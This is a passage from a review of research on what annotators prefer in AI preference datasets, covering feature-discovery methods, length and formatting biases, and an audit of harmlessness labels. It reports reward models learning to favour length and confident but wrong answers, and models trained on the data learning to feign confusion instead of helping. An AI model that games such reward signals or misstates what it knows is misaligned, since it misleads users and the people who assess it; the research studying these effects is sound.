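Next, GPT-5 writes descriptions of each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes in a phrase what separates the responses, repeating this five times with different examples. GPT-5-mini then sees only the description, reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits it better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between those marks and the autoencoder's values. The researchers keep the best description for each feature, but drop the feature if the correlation could easily be due to chance, allowing for the number of features tested. On HH-RLHF,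 24 of the 32 features remained.

This test is easy to pass, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average correlation across seven datasets was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The descriptions are therefore rough guides, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the pairs behind a feature before relying on its wording. Simpler methods do worse. Principal component analysis, an older technique for compressing data, produced an average of about 5 usable descriptions out of 32, compared with nearly 20 for the autoencoder.

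This is the first step that uses the annotators' choices. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the winner from the feature's value and the difference in word count. The regression includes length because annotators in many datasets favour longer responses, and without it, features that merely indicate a longer response would show up as preferences. The researchers report the result as a win-rate change, which is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has the feature minus its chance when B has it, with the difference in length held fixed. Since they assign the labels A and B at random, a win-rate change of 14 points means that the response with the feature wins about 57% of the time, not 64%.

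Each of these regressions contains one feature plus length, so two features that often appear together can each pick up some of the other's effect. Sharma and colleagues instead put all 23 of their features into one regression. To check for such overlap, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 still predicted the choice, including all ten from HH-RLHF. They also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results therefore cover conversations about taste, advice and values, but not mathematics or code.

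Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. The method never uses these explanations, so they can help check whether its features match what annotators had in mind. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched in 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The gap is large, but the judge was told to ignore direction, so a match means only that the annotator mentioned the same topic. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features above easy to interpret and 41 of them useful. On HH-RLHF, repeating the procedure with another embedding model or another random starting point produced similar features.

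### Principles proposed by a language model

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do the reverse, starting with choices between responses and looking for principles that would reproduce them.

A language model reads each pair of responses with the preferred one marked and proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups rules that say nearly the same thing and keeps one at random from each group. For each pair, the language model then uses each remaining rule to vote for one response, or marks the rule as irrelevant. The program discards rules that don't help reproduce the annotators' choices and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect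 ones, and the top few form the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduces on pairs that were not used to write it. Language models already share many of people's preferences, so a model may score well on ordinary data without help from the rules. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that people had judged. Without a constitution, the model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. With one derived from half of the reversed pairs, it agreed with 61% of the other half, which shows that the rules carried information about the choices. But in a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with rules that worked for GPT-4o, so the score also depends on which model applies them.

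Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten best features per dataset. After controlling for length and the method's other features, 43 of their 50 features predicted annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The counts were closer on HH-RLHF, with nine predictive features for their method and seven for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets of features into one regression for PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's features were predictive, compared with four of theirs. They were evaluating their own method, and they acknowledge that counting features isn't the only way to compare the two.

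Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad rules, such as one for answering directly and with specifics, while the autoencoder picks up narrower features. None of the ten rules for Arena captured its voters' preference for unsafe responses, and the 10% threshold may make Inverse Constitutional AI miss some other narrow features. Because it starts from pairs with the winner marked, it can only describe expressed preferences. The autoencoder's first two steps don't use the choices, so they also show which preferences a dataset could measure.

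### How much of the choice the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much such features leave out by comparing predictions from the 32 features with those from the full embeddings and from a reward model they trained on the same dataset. They scored each by AUC, which measures how well predictions separate chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last column below shows the features' AUC minus 0.5, divided by the reward model's AUC minus 0.5.

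| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On Arena, a short list of describable features predicts choices almost as well as a reward model does, although even the reward model is far from perfect. HH-RLHF is the outlier. The reward model predicts its choices better than those in any other dataset here except Reddit, so they aren't unusually random. But the features recover less than a third of the signal that the reward model captures, so any list of HH-RLHF's preferences from this method is badly incomplete.

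One possible reason is that the researchers analysed HH-RLHF as a single dataset, although annotators had answered opposite questions in its two halves. As a hypothetical example, if the more direct answer won 65% of 44,000 helpfulness pairs and 35% of 42,000 harmlessness pairs, it would win 28,600 and 14,700 pairs respectively. Its combined total would be 43,300 of 86,000, or 50.3%, so the pooled data would show almost no link between directness and annotators' choices, despite a substantial link in each half.

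Anthropic collected 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so the two effects would cancel less completely in the real dataset. The same two win rates would give a pooled rate of about 57%. Annotators would appear to have a mild preference for directness, when their true preference is twice as strong for helpfulness and reversed for harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, a feature for offering apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of substance separates the responses in 26% of pairs but changes the win rate by only 3 points. Pooling would produce such a small change, but so would annotators who don't care much about the feature.

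If pooling is the problem, adding the prompt to the model's input should help, because the prompt usually indicates which kind of conversation it came from. Including the prompt did not improve the AUC on HH-RLHF (0.645 with it, 0.647 without). An additive model gives a refusal the same weight whatever the prompt. Interaction terms multiply information about the prompt by information about the response, so a refusal can count in a response's favour after a question about burglary and against it after one about laundry. Adding these terms to the embeddings raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

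The interaction terms close about a fifth of the gap to the reward model, so pooling the two halves of the data probably explains some of the shortfall, and perhaps more than these fairly crude terms can detect. Sharma and colleagues' 23 features did about as well as a large reward model on data from the helpfulness half alone, which also suggests that pooling matters. But GPT-4 read the prompt when it labelled those features, and that could explain their success instead. Running the autoencoder on each half separately would be a cleaner test.

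Some of what predicts a choice may be hard to describe briefly. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used the same autoencoder design to study choices by three language models on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. The autoencoder gave 32 features, 18 of them describable, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. The study then trained a neural network to predict the choices from the prompt and both responses, and extracted 32 features from inside that network. The AUCs rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of the features had a description that passed the test. These were language models' choices, and people's may be messier.

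### Why one study finds 4.8% refusals and another 72%

Studies can get very different numbers even for a simple feature like refusal. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF are refusals, while Revel and colleagues found 4.8% for both. The two studies used the same 160,800 training pairs, so the difference must come from what they counted as a refusal.

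*SEAL* counts a last response as a refusal if GPT-4 Turbo judged, given the whole conversation, that it declined the user's request. Oprea and Bâra use a "refusal indicator" but never define it. They probably applied it to whole conversations, because HH-RLHF stores each response with everything that came before it, and the sample rows in their paper show these full conversations as the "chosen" and "rejected" texts. The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last response, so applying the indicator to all of the text would make the two refusal rates almost equal whatever annotators preferred.

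Counting whole conversations isn't enough to reach 72%, though. If each of four responses had a 4.8% chance of being a refusal, only about 18% of conversations would contain one. The indicator must also be much looser. It may match phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" wherever they occur, including in the user's own messages, but this is a guess.

The autoencoder results fit the lower figure better. If 4.8% of responses on each side are refusals, at most 9.6% of pairs can contain exactly one refusal. Movva and colleagues found that in 9% of pairs, the responses differed in whether they went along with a violent or illegal request or refused it.

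Oprea and Bâra conclude that refusing does little to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. The 4.8% figures support this conclusion better than their own figures do, but only for the two halves of HH-RLHF combined. Refusals could be regularly rejected in one half and regularly chosen in the other, and the combined rates could still be equal. A feature can also help predict choices even when its average is the same in chosen and rejected responses. Adding the refusal indicator to a text-based model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.76.

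### What a correlation cannot show

A feature can be associated with rejected responses even if annotators don't dislike it. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability were much less likely to be chosen, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. For example, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a response about renting or buying second-hand. Annotators probably rejected such responses because they answered a different question, even though the regression result looks like a dislike of sustainability.

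A win-rate change is also an average over people. On average, the same annotators were strongly against prose where a list would do, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred the prose. They could estimate this only because Community Alignment identifies its annotators and has many choices from each. None of the other datasets they studied has enough such data.

Deliberately changing a feature gives better evidence of cause, and researchers have done this with reward models. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of HH-RLHF's pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original choices fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in how positive the wording sounded had a clear effect. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* uses an autoencoder inside the reward model, so individual features can be switched off. Switching off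 a feature for saying "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

These experiments show what changes a reward model's score, but not what influenced the annotators' choices. In HH-RLHF pairs where only one response contained "I don't know", annotators rejected that response 230 times and chose it 165 times. To find out whether the phrase itself made them less likely to choose a response, someone would have to add it to a response, change nothing else, and ask people to choose again.

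## What wins helpfulness comparisons

In the five datasets that Movva and colleagues studied most closely, responses that directly answered the question beat responses that avoided it, and headings and lists often helped too. The effect of tone is much less predictable. The same kind of joke can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs that differ on it |
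|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions, with no ethical or philosophical reframing | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
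| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without a request for clarification | +31 | 19% |

All these changes hold the difference in word count fixed. As before, a change of +36 points means a win rate of about 68%.

Effect sizes are hard to compare across datasets. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-rated responses. For Reddit, they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser. Both rules remove close comparisons, which makes preferences look stronger.

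The HH-RLHF figures combine helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so they don't measure helpfulness alone. About 73% of the comparisons Anthropic collected were for helpfulness. If deflecting was equally common in both sets and made no difference in red-teaming conversations, the penalty for it in helpfulness conversations would have to be about 19 points to produce the combined figure of 14. If deflecting helped in red-teaming, the penalty would be larger.

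### Answers, questions and admissions of ignorance

In Community Alignment, the losing response often turned a practical question into a discussion of ethics, philosophy or society. Such responses were common because Zhang and colleagues had asked a model for answers that reflected diverse values. A dataset with fewer of them would probably show a smaller advantage for directness.

Annotators also usually prefer specifics. In Community Alignment, actionable steps gained 17 points over abstract advice about mindset, and responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lost 25 points. But in PRISM, concrete suggestions made almost no difference, and general emotional support gained 7 points over practical advice. On Reddit, anecdotes and encouragement gained 10 points over concrete guidance, possibly because people who take personal problems to a forum want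 support more than advice.

Clarifying questions tend to lose, although the kind of question matters. In HH-RLHF, avoiding a generic "tell me more" gained 4 points, while specific details, including well-aimed questions, gained 6. If someone has spilled wine on a wool jumper, "Can you tell me more about your problem?" wastes a turn, but the answer to "Does the label say dry-clean only?" could change the advice. However, one HH-RLHF feature showed a gain of 3 points for asking for clarification instead of giving information. This may be due to the red-teaming half of the data, where asking a question can be a polite way to avoid helping with a harmful request, such as one about burglary.

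The timing of the comparison also works against questions, because annotators choose before they have seen the better answer a question might lead to. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this in HelpSteer3's guidelines by letting annotators assume that the conversation will continue and telling them that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. In PRISM, a follow-up question lowered a response's score by 5 points, although Zhang and colleagues quote a participant who complained that the model hadn't asked any.

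Uncertainty hurts a response most when it replaces an answer, which lost 14 points in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM. Qualifying an answer is much safer. In Community Alignment, making a recommendation depend on the user's circumstances gained a point. In PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects like abortion and religion, responses that asserted a definite opinion did 8 points worse than those that stayed neutral. PRISM's participants also disliked responses that declined to express any view on a controversial topic (−14), so they seem to have wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking a side.

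### Headings and lists

Formatting is the most common difference between responses on Arena, where a response with headings, lists and bold type wins about 60% of the time against one without them. The effect is larger in Community Alignment, where prose wins about 26% of the time against a list. When users there asked for a draft, prose without an outline or letter template lost 35 points.

People don't always prefer lists, though. On Arena, responses without lists or multiple options gained 6 points, perhaps because some users wanted one finished piece of writing. In PRISM, a single general answer gained 5 points over a list or a set of steps. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to stay within 50 words, and a list that short is hardly easier to read than a sentence. In Community Alignment, annotators differ over lists more than over any other feature.

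These figures alone can't show that the lists caused the wins. Better models may use more lists, and Movva and colleagues' regressions adjust for length but not for which model wrote a response.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by changing the formatting itself. They had a language model answer 100 short questions from Arena. A model then rewrote each answer as a list and rewrote that list back into prose. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided. Because both versions were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

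The reward models and language-model judges in the study chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. This is fairly strong evidence that formatting itself sways people, at least on short English questions, although rewriting a response can change more than its layout.

The effect is weaker in ordinary preference data. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training set, structured responses beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time. Ordinary responses also differ in content, which can outweigh the formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these choices as human, but Wang and colleagues report that the training set, Skywork, combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. The 65.5% therefore doesn't measure human preference alone.

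### Tone

To compare tone across datasets, Movva and colleagues listed twelve features and had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, but PRISM's participants disliked that feature most. A critical stance that stressed harms and drawbacks helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

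Some of this probably comes from the topics people discussed. A joke suits a question about naming a cat better than one about abortion. The datasets also differ in who chose the preferred responses, whether they were paid, and who wrote the responses, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

PRISM's participants also disliked reminders that they were talking to a machine, and responses that left them out gained 8 points. Small courtesies helped in HH-RLHF, where responses gained 8 points for a closing question such as "Anything else?" and lost 5 for failing to acknowledge a user's thanks.

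The reversals matter because developers commonly combine datasets. If Arena's votes favour emojis and PRISM's ratings count against them, a single reward model trained on both may learn a weak average preference that suits neither setting. It could also learn to reward emojis for some kinds of prompt and penalise them for others, but only if the prompts in the two datasets differ enough for the model to tell them apart.

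### Length

Chosen responses in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra report averages of 956 and 940 characters, with medians of 739 and 716. They appear to have counted whole conversations, as they probably did for refusals, so a typical response is shorter than these figures. The average difference between the final responses is still 16 characters, or about three words.

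An average length difference of three words is small, but larger preferences in opposite directions may partly cancel out. For example, people could prefer longer responses for helpfulness and shorter ones for harmlessness. Adding length to Oprea and Bâra's text-based model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.77, so length helps somewhat to predict which response people prefer.

A modest preference for length in the data can have a large effect in training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer responses. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). Responses became longer in all three settings. On WebGPT,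 the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores before and after training within each band. If the gains had been unrelated to length, scores should have risen about as much within the bands as they did overall. The rise within bands was 2% of the overall rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

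reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

One formula scores responses by length, regardless of meaning. With a target of 156 tokens, a 156-token response scores 1 and a 78-token response scores 0.5. On WebGPT, models trained with this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

Language models simulated human annotators to judge these comparisons, and they may favour longer responses. But length alone can't explain the wins. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the results on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those from length-only training, yet they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model learned to be more descriptive instead. If so,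 rewarding length did improve the responses somewhat.

The reward models were the main source of the problem. Their scores correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT), even though longer responses had only a slight advantage in the original choices. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that length favoured neither side, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from those comparisons apart from length.

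Researchers now usually adjust for length before looking for other preferences, and many preferences remain. These include all those in this section's first table, such as the 44-point advantage for informative answers in PRISM. However, the adjustment can make some descriptions hard to interpret. On Reddit, concise advice gained 31 points and long explanations or personal anecdotes gained 29. Length was held fixed in both cases, so "long" presumably refers to something else, such as the amount of detail or the presence of a story.

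Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length directly by having a model pad answers with redundant text. The reward models and language-model judges chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. The judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness, so a language model is a poor substitute for a person for judging whether extra words help.

Repeated training can strengthen whatever preferences a model starts with. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied training in rounds, where a model writes new responses, labels them and learns from the labels. With each round, the mix of features in its responses moved further from the original. A method that kept the mix stable also reduced the bias toward length, although the researchers hadn't designed it to. They used labels from GPT-4 in place of human choices,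 so the result is more about training than about people's tastes.

### Accuracy and its appearance

Anthropic told HH-RLHF's crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts. As an example, they note that workers often preferred responses with broken links. Clicking a link takes a second, so workers who missed a broken one were unlikely to catch a wrong date or a misquoted law. In the reader's count in the previous section, links did not help responses overall, but that count covers both halves of the data and doesn't separate working links from broken ones.

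The reward model trained on these choices made a similar mistake. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it picked the better response 86% of the time. In the three pairs it got most confidently wrong, it preferred a polished but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance.

The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. One response apologised for not knowing and suggested using Google. The other claimed to have found its information on a government website and gave a fluent account of the Electoral College, but it said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 votes to win. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward model scored the second response much higher.

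This example is weaker evidence about annotators than it may seem, because no crowdworker chose between the two responses. Anthropic's researchers wrote the fluent but misleading one, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so it may have misjudged the response because the writing was unfamiliar. The honest response was also nearly useless, while the misleading one at least explained that electors choose the president, though it gave the wrong numbers.

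Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF's 14-point penalty for uncertainty. A model could learn never to express uncertainty, even when it doesn't know the answer. They cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. An assertive style therefore affected how accurate they thought an answer was, as well as how much they liked it.

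Not every sign of expertise persuades people. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add unnecessary technical terms, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in a sentence about exercise and blood pressure. They also replaced specific claims with a larger number of vague ones. Reward models chose both kinds of rewrite much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

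False claims also do badly when they are easy to spot. In 9% of Arena's pairs, one response claimed that the model could make images and the other admitted that it couldn't. Responses that claimed the ability did 3 points worse. Voters could see that no picture had appeared, but they would have had to look up the number of electors.

None of this evidence measures how often annotators choose a response with false claims. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before their analysis, so their win-rate changes can't show how much accuracy affects annotators' choices. Measuring that would require an expert to check every factual claim in a set of ordinary response pairs.

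### The reasons annotators give

Written reasons are another way to find out what annotators value. Every annotator for HelpSteer3 wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice. Wang and colleagues counted how many explanations contained words associated with each of five qualities:

| Quality | All | General | Science | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
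| Correctness | 49.4% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |

The categories are broad. Correctness includes "complete" and "informative" as well as "accurate", so 49.4% overstates how often annotators mentioned factual truth. Coherence includes "direct", "relevant" and "list". Verbosity includes both "concise" and "detailed", so a mention doesn't show which one the annotator wanted. The percentages also depend on how much people wrote. Explanations in HelpSteer2, the previous dataset, were more than twice as long, and 67.7% of them mentioned correctness.

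The guidelines probably also shaped these explanations. Annotators were supposed to put accuracy and following instructions ahead of clarity, and to consider length only to break ties, with a slight preference for the shorter response. In one worked example, a response that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names the wrong winner but gets the other details right. Annotators with these instructions would probably mention correctness even if the formatting had swayed them. But they could search the web to check claims, so many may really have chosen the more accurate response.

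Community Alignment allows a closer check because researchers can compare stated reasons with measured features for the same choices. Annotators explained 44% of their comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues had people audit the explanations for quality. As the previous section described, most explanations in a sample of 5,000 mentioned a feature that the autoencoder had found in the pair. Each feature matched between 32 and 866 explanations.

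One annotator explained that they chose a list of stops for a cycling trip because it made the route easier to read and understand. Another preferred an answer about the language level needed at work because it distinguished between jobs, and called another response too strict. A third praised a restaurant suggestion for its local and sustainable ingredients. On average, though, responses in this dataset that stressed sustainability did 34 points worse, and the topic was often irrelevant.

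It is reassuring when the reasons annotators give match the features of the responses they prefer, but people are not very good at explaining their own choices. An annotator may choose a response because it looks organised and then write that it was more informative. Their explanation is good evidence of what they noticed but weaker evidence of why they chose the response.

### Real help or surface appeal

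Directness and structure probably do help users. Someone planning a cycling trip needs to know where to stop, and a list makes the stops easy to find. Paid annotators in several countries, Arena voters and Reddit readers all tend to prefer direct answers, which suggests the preference is not just a quirk of one group. HelpSteer3's guidelines include readable formatting as a secondary part of quality.

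*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public arena for comparing models, warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. It treats many such biases as part of human judgement rather than as annotation errors, which makes them hard to remove when collecting votes. It also mentions evidence that the opening of a response has too much influence on the choice. A response with a direct first sentence could therefore win even if the rest of it is poor.

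More win rates won't settle the question, because lists would win under either explanation. An experiment that varied accuracy and formatting separately could help. Suppose a correct answer beats an incorrect one 80% of the time when both are in prose, and a list beats prose with the same content 65% of the time. If annotators treat formatting as a bonus on top of accuracy, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the correct answer will still win 80% of the time when both answers are lists. If only the incorrect answer is a list, the correct one should win about 68% of the time.

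The comparison between two lists is the most informative. If the correct answer won only 65% of the time, lists would be making errors harder to notice. If it won 90% of the time, they would be helping people find errors, and the preference for lists would look much more like good judgement. The same design would work for confident wording, which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's results suggest makes errors harder to see.

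Researchers could also vary the request. Lists should help with a route or a recipe but not with a letter of condolence. If annotators preferred lists equally for all three, habit or appearance would more likely explain the preference.

The most direct test would measure what people can do with an answer rather than which answer they prefer. Researchers could give one group the cycling route as a list and another group the same route in prose, then ask both to plan the trip. If the list group made fewer mistakes or finished sooner, the list helped.

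## What wins harmlessness comparisons

Polite refusals are a minority of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 chosen conversations from the harmlessness half, a tenth of the total, and judged only 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though presumably less so than the rejected responses.

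### What the chosen responses look like

The auditors did the reading themselves. They worked out three categories on 400 conversations and then applied them to a random sample. Here is an imaginary pair for each category:

| Category | Share of chosen responses | Request | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | How to read a neighbour's email | Declines, explains that this is illegal and suggests talking to the neighbour | Suggests guessing the answers to the security questions |
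| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Insults for a colleague who stammers | Says it doesn't understand and asks for more detail | Supplies three insults |
| Harmful | 43.7% | How to leave a restaurant without paying | Suggests slipping out when it gets busy | Suggests a seat by the door, a false name and the best moment to run |

A response was acceptable if the model declined for safety reasons, or explained what was wrong with the request and perhaps gave advice. Unhelpful responses included nonsense, repetitions of the question, failures to understand it and requests for more information. In one real conversation, a user asked for a list of perverse words and the model replied with a placeholder in angle brackets. Harmful responses answered the request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

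A chosen response can still be very harmful. In one real pair, a user posing as a detective wants to frame somebody for a murder and has a homeless man in mind. The rejected response suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too, while the chosen one asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice because both options were harmful and the worker could only say which was worse.

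If the workers and the auditors had the same idea of harm, the rejected response must also have been harmful in that 43.7% of cases. Other safety datasets, including Meta's, have a similar problem. In BeaverTails, which drew on Anthropic's red-teaming data, annotators marked 45% of the preferred responses as harmful. In a test set of only 58 harmlessness examples, also derived from Anthropic's data, the auditors found a better mix, with 62% acceptable and 12% harmful.

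### Less harmful or harmless?

In the dataset's defence, its labels were always meant to compare the two responses in a pair. Training on pairs can also push a model well past anything in the data, as Geng and colleagues showed with section headings. In the restaurant pair, the chosen response gives the thief less help than the rejected one, so a model that continues in that direction may end up giving no help.

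This works less well for the unhelpful responses. The chosen response to the request for insults differs from the rejected one in two ways, since it contains no insults and it professes confusion. Training on such pairs can reward both. To learn that a clear refusal is better than feigned confusion, a reward model would need pairs in which the refusal won. But a worker who has to say which response is more harmful has no reason to favour either of them. (Models that the auditors trained on the full dataset did pick up the habit of saying that they didn't understand.)

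Bai and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own data. They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, which made harmlessness easier to learn than helpfulness. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. The data gave models little guidance on how to do this after the first turn, because workers had always picked the worse response. The auditors' acceptable category includes plain refusals, so responses like a hostage negotiator's must make up less than 11.8% of the chosen ones.

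That figure depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. The auditors required the model to refuse or to explain the harm, but some of the workers' prompts were harmless. One worker asked what noises dinosaurs made. A sensible answer would be fine, but it doesn't fit any of the audit's three categories, which are refusals, failures and harmful answers. The audit also counts requests for more information as failures. Some of them probably were, but "Why do you want to know that?" can be a reasonable reply to a worrying question.

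Earlier turns may also have affected the harmful category, since red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful response. The audit sometimes describes its labels as applying to conversations and sometimes to responses. If the auditors considered the earlier turns, they may have called some conversations harmful because of a reply that the worker had already marked as worse.

The auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time to check their labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50. Given the category sizes, this means the two labels matched for roughly 70% of the conversations. In one disputed case, the model said it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable. But the totals for each category hardly changed, so the overall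 shares are more reliable than the label on any single response, at least for people who accept the auditors' definitions.

Even if half of the chosen responses counted as unhelpful were really acceptable, only about a third of all chosen responses would be acceptable.

### Tone and compliance

The audit describes the winning responses but doesn't systematically compare them with the losing ones. Movva and colleagues made that comparison for three datasets with many harmful requests. As before, they calculated the changes with the difference in word count held fixed.

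| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs that differ on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | No practical advice on doing something harmful or unethical | +14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | No emotions or moral judgements | −5 | 11% |
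| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Practical advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing | −30 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief reply without explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
| Arena | Refusing the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |

The HH-RLHF figures combine the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the dataset. This matters less for violent and illegal requests, because few people who wanted ordinary help would have made them. If all pairs with such requests come from the harmlessness half, which was collected by red-teaming, they make up about a third of that half.

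A refusal won only about 57% of the time against a response that went along with a violent or illegal request. This is surprisingly low, given that workers were asked to pick the more harmful response. Part of the reason is probably that the descriptions of these features are only rough guides, so some of the pairs behind the figure don't contain a clear refusal and a clear case of compliance. Workers also had no definition of harm, so a worker might have thought an insulting refusal was worse than a useless tip about burglary.

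Tone mattered about as much as compliance. Anthropic had invited workers to provoke toxic language, and swearing is easy to spot, so a rude response was a natural choice for the more harmful one. But people asking for ordinary help may also dislike profanity, and the combined figure doesn't separate the two groups. Annotators slightly preferred responses that expressed some emotion or moral judgement, which suggests they didn't want the model to sound completely detached.

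For PKU-SafeRLHF, Movva and colleagues used the version with one overall label per pair, a label that combines several attributes. Fulfilling a harmful request reduced a response's chance of winning much more than in HH-RLHF, and a complying response beat a refusal only about 33% of the time. Several of the 16 describable features concern whether the response complies or refuses, as expected in a dataset built around risky requests.

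Brief replies without an explanation did almost as badly, winning about 36% of the time. Since the regression adjusts for word count, annotators were probably reacting more to the lack of explanation or guidance than to the length. Verbose, reflective replies gained 10 points over concise ones.

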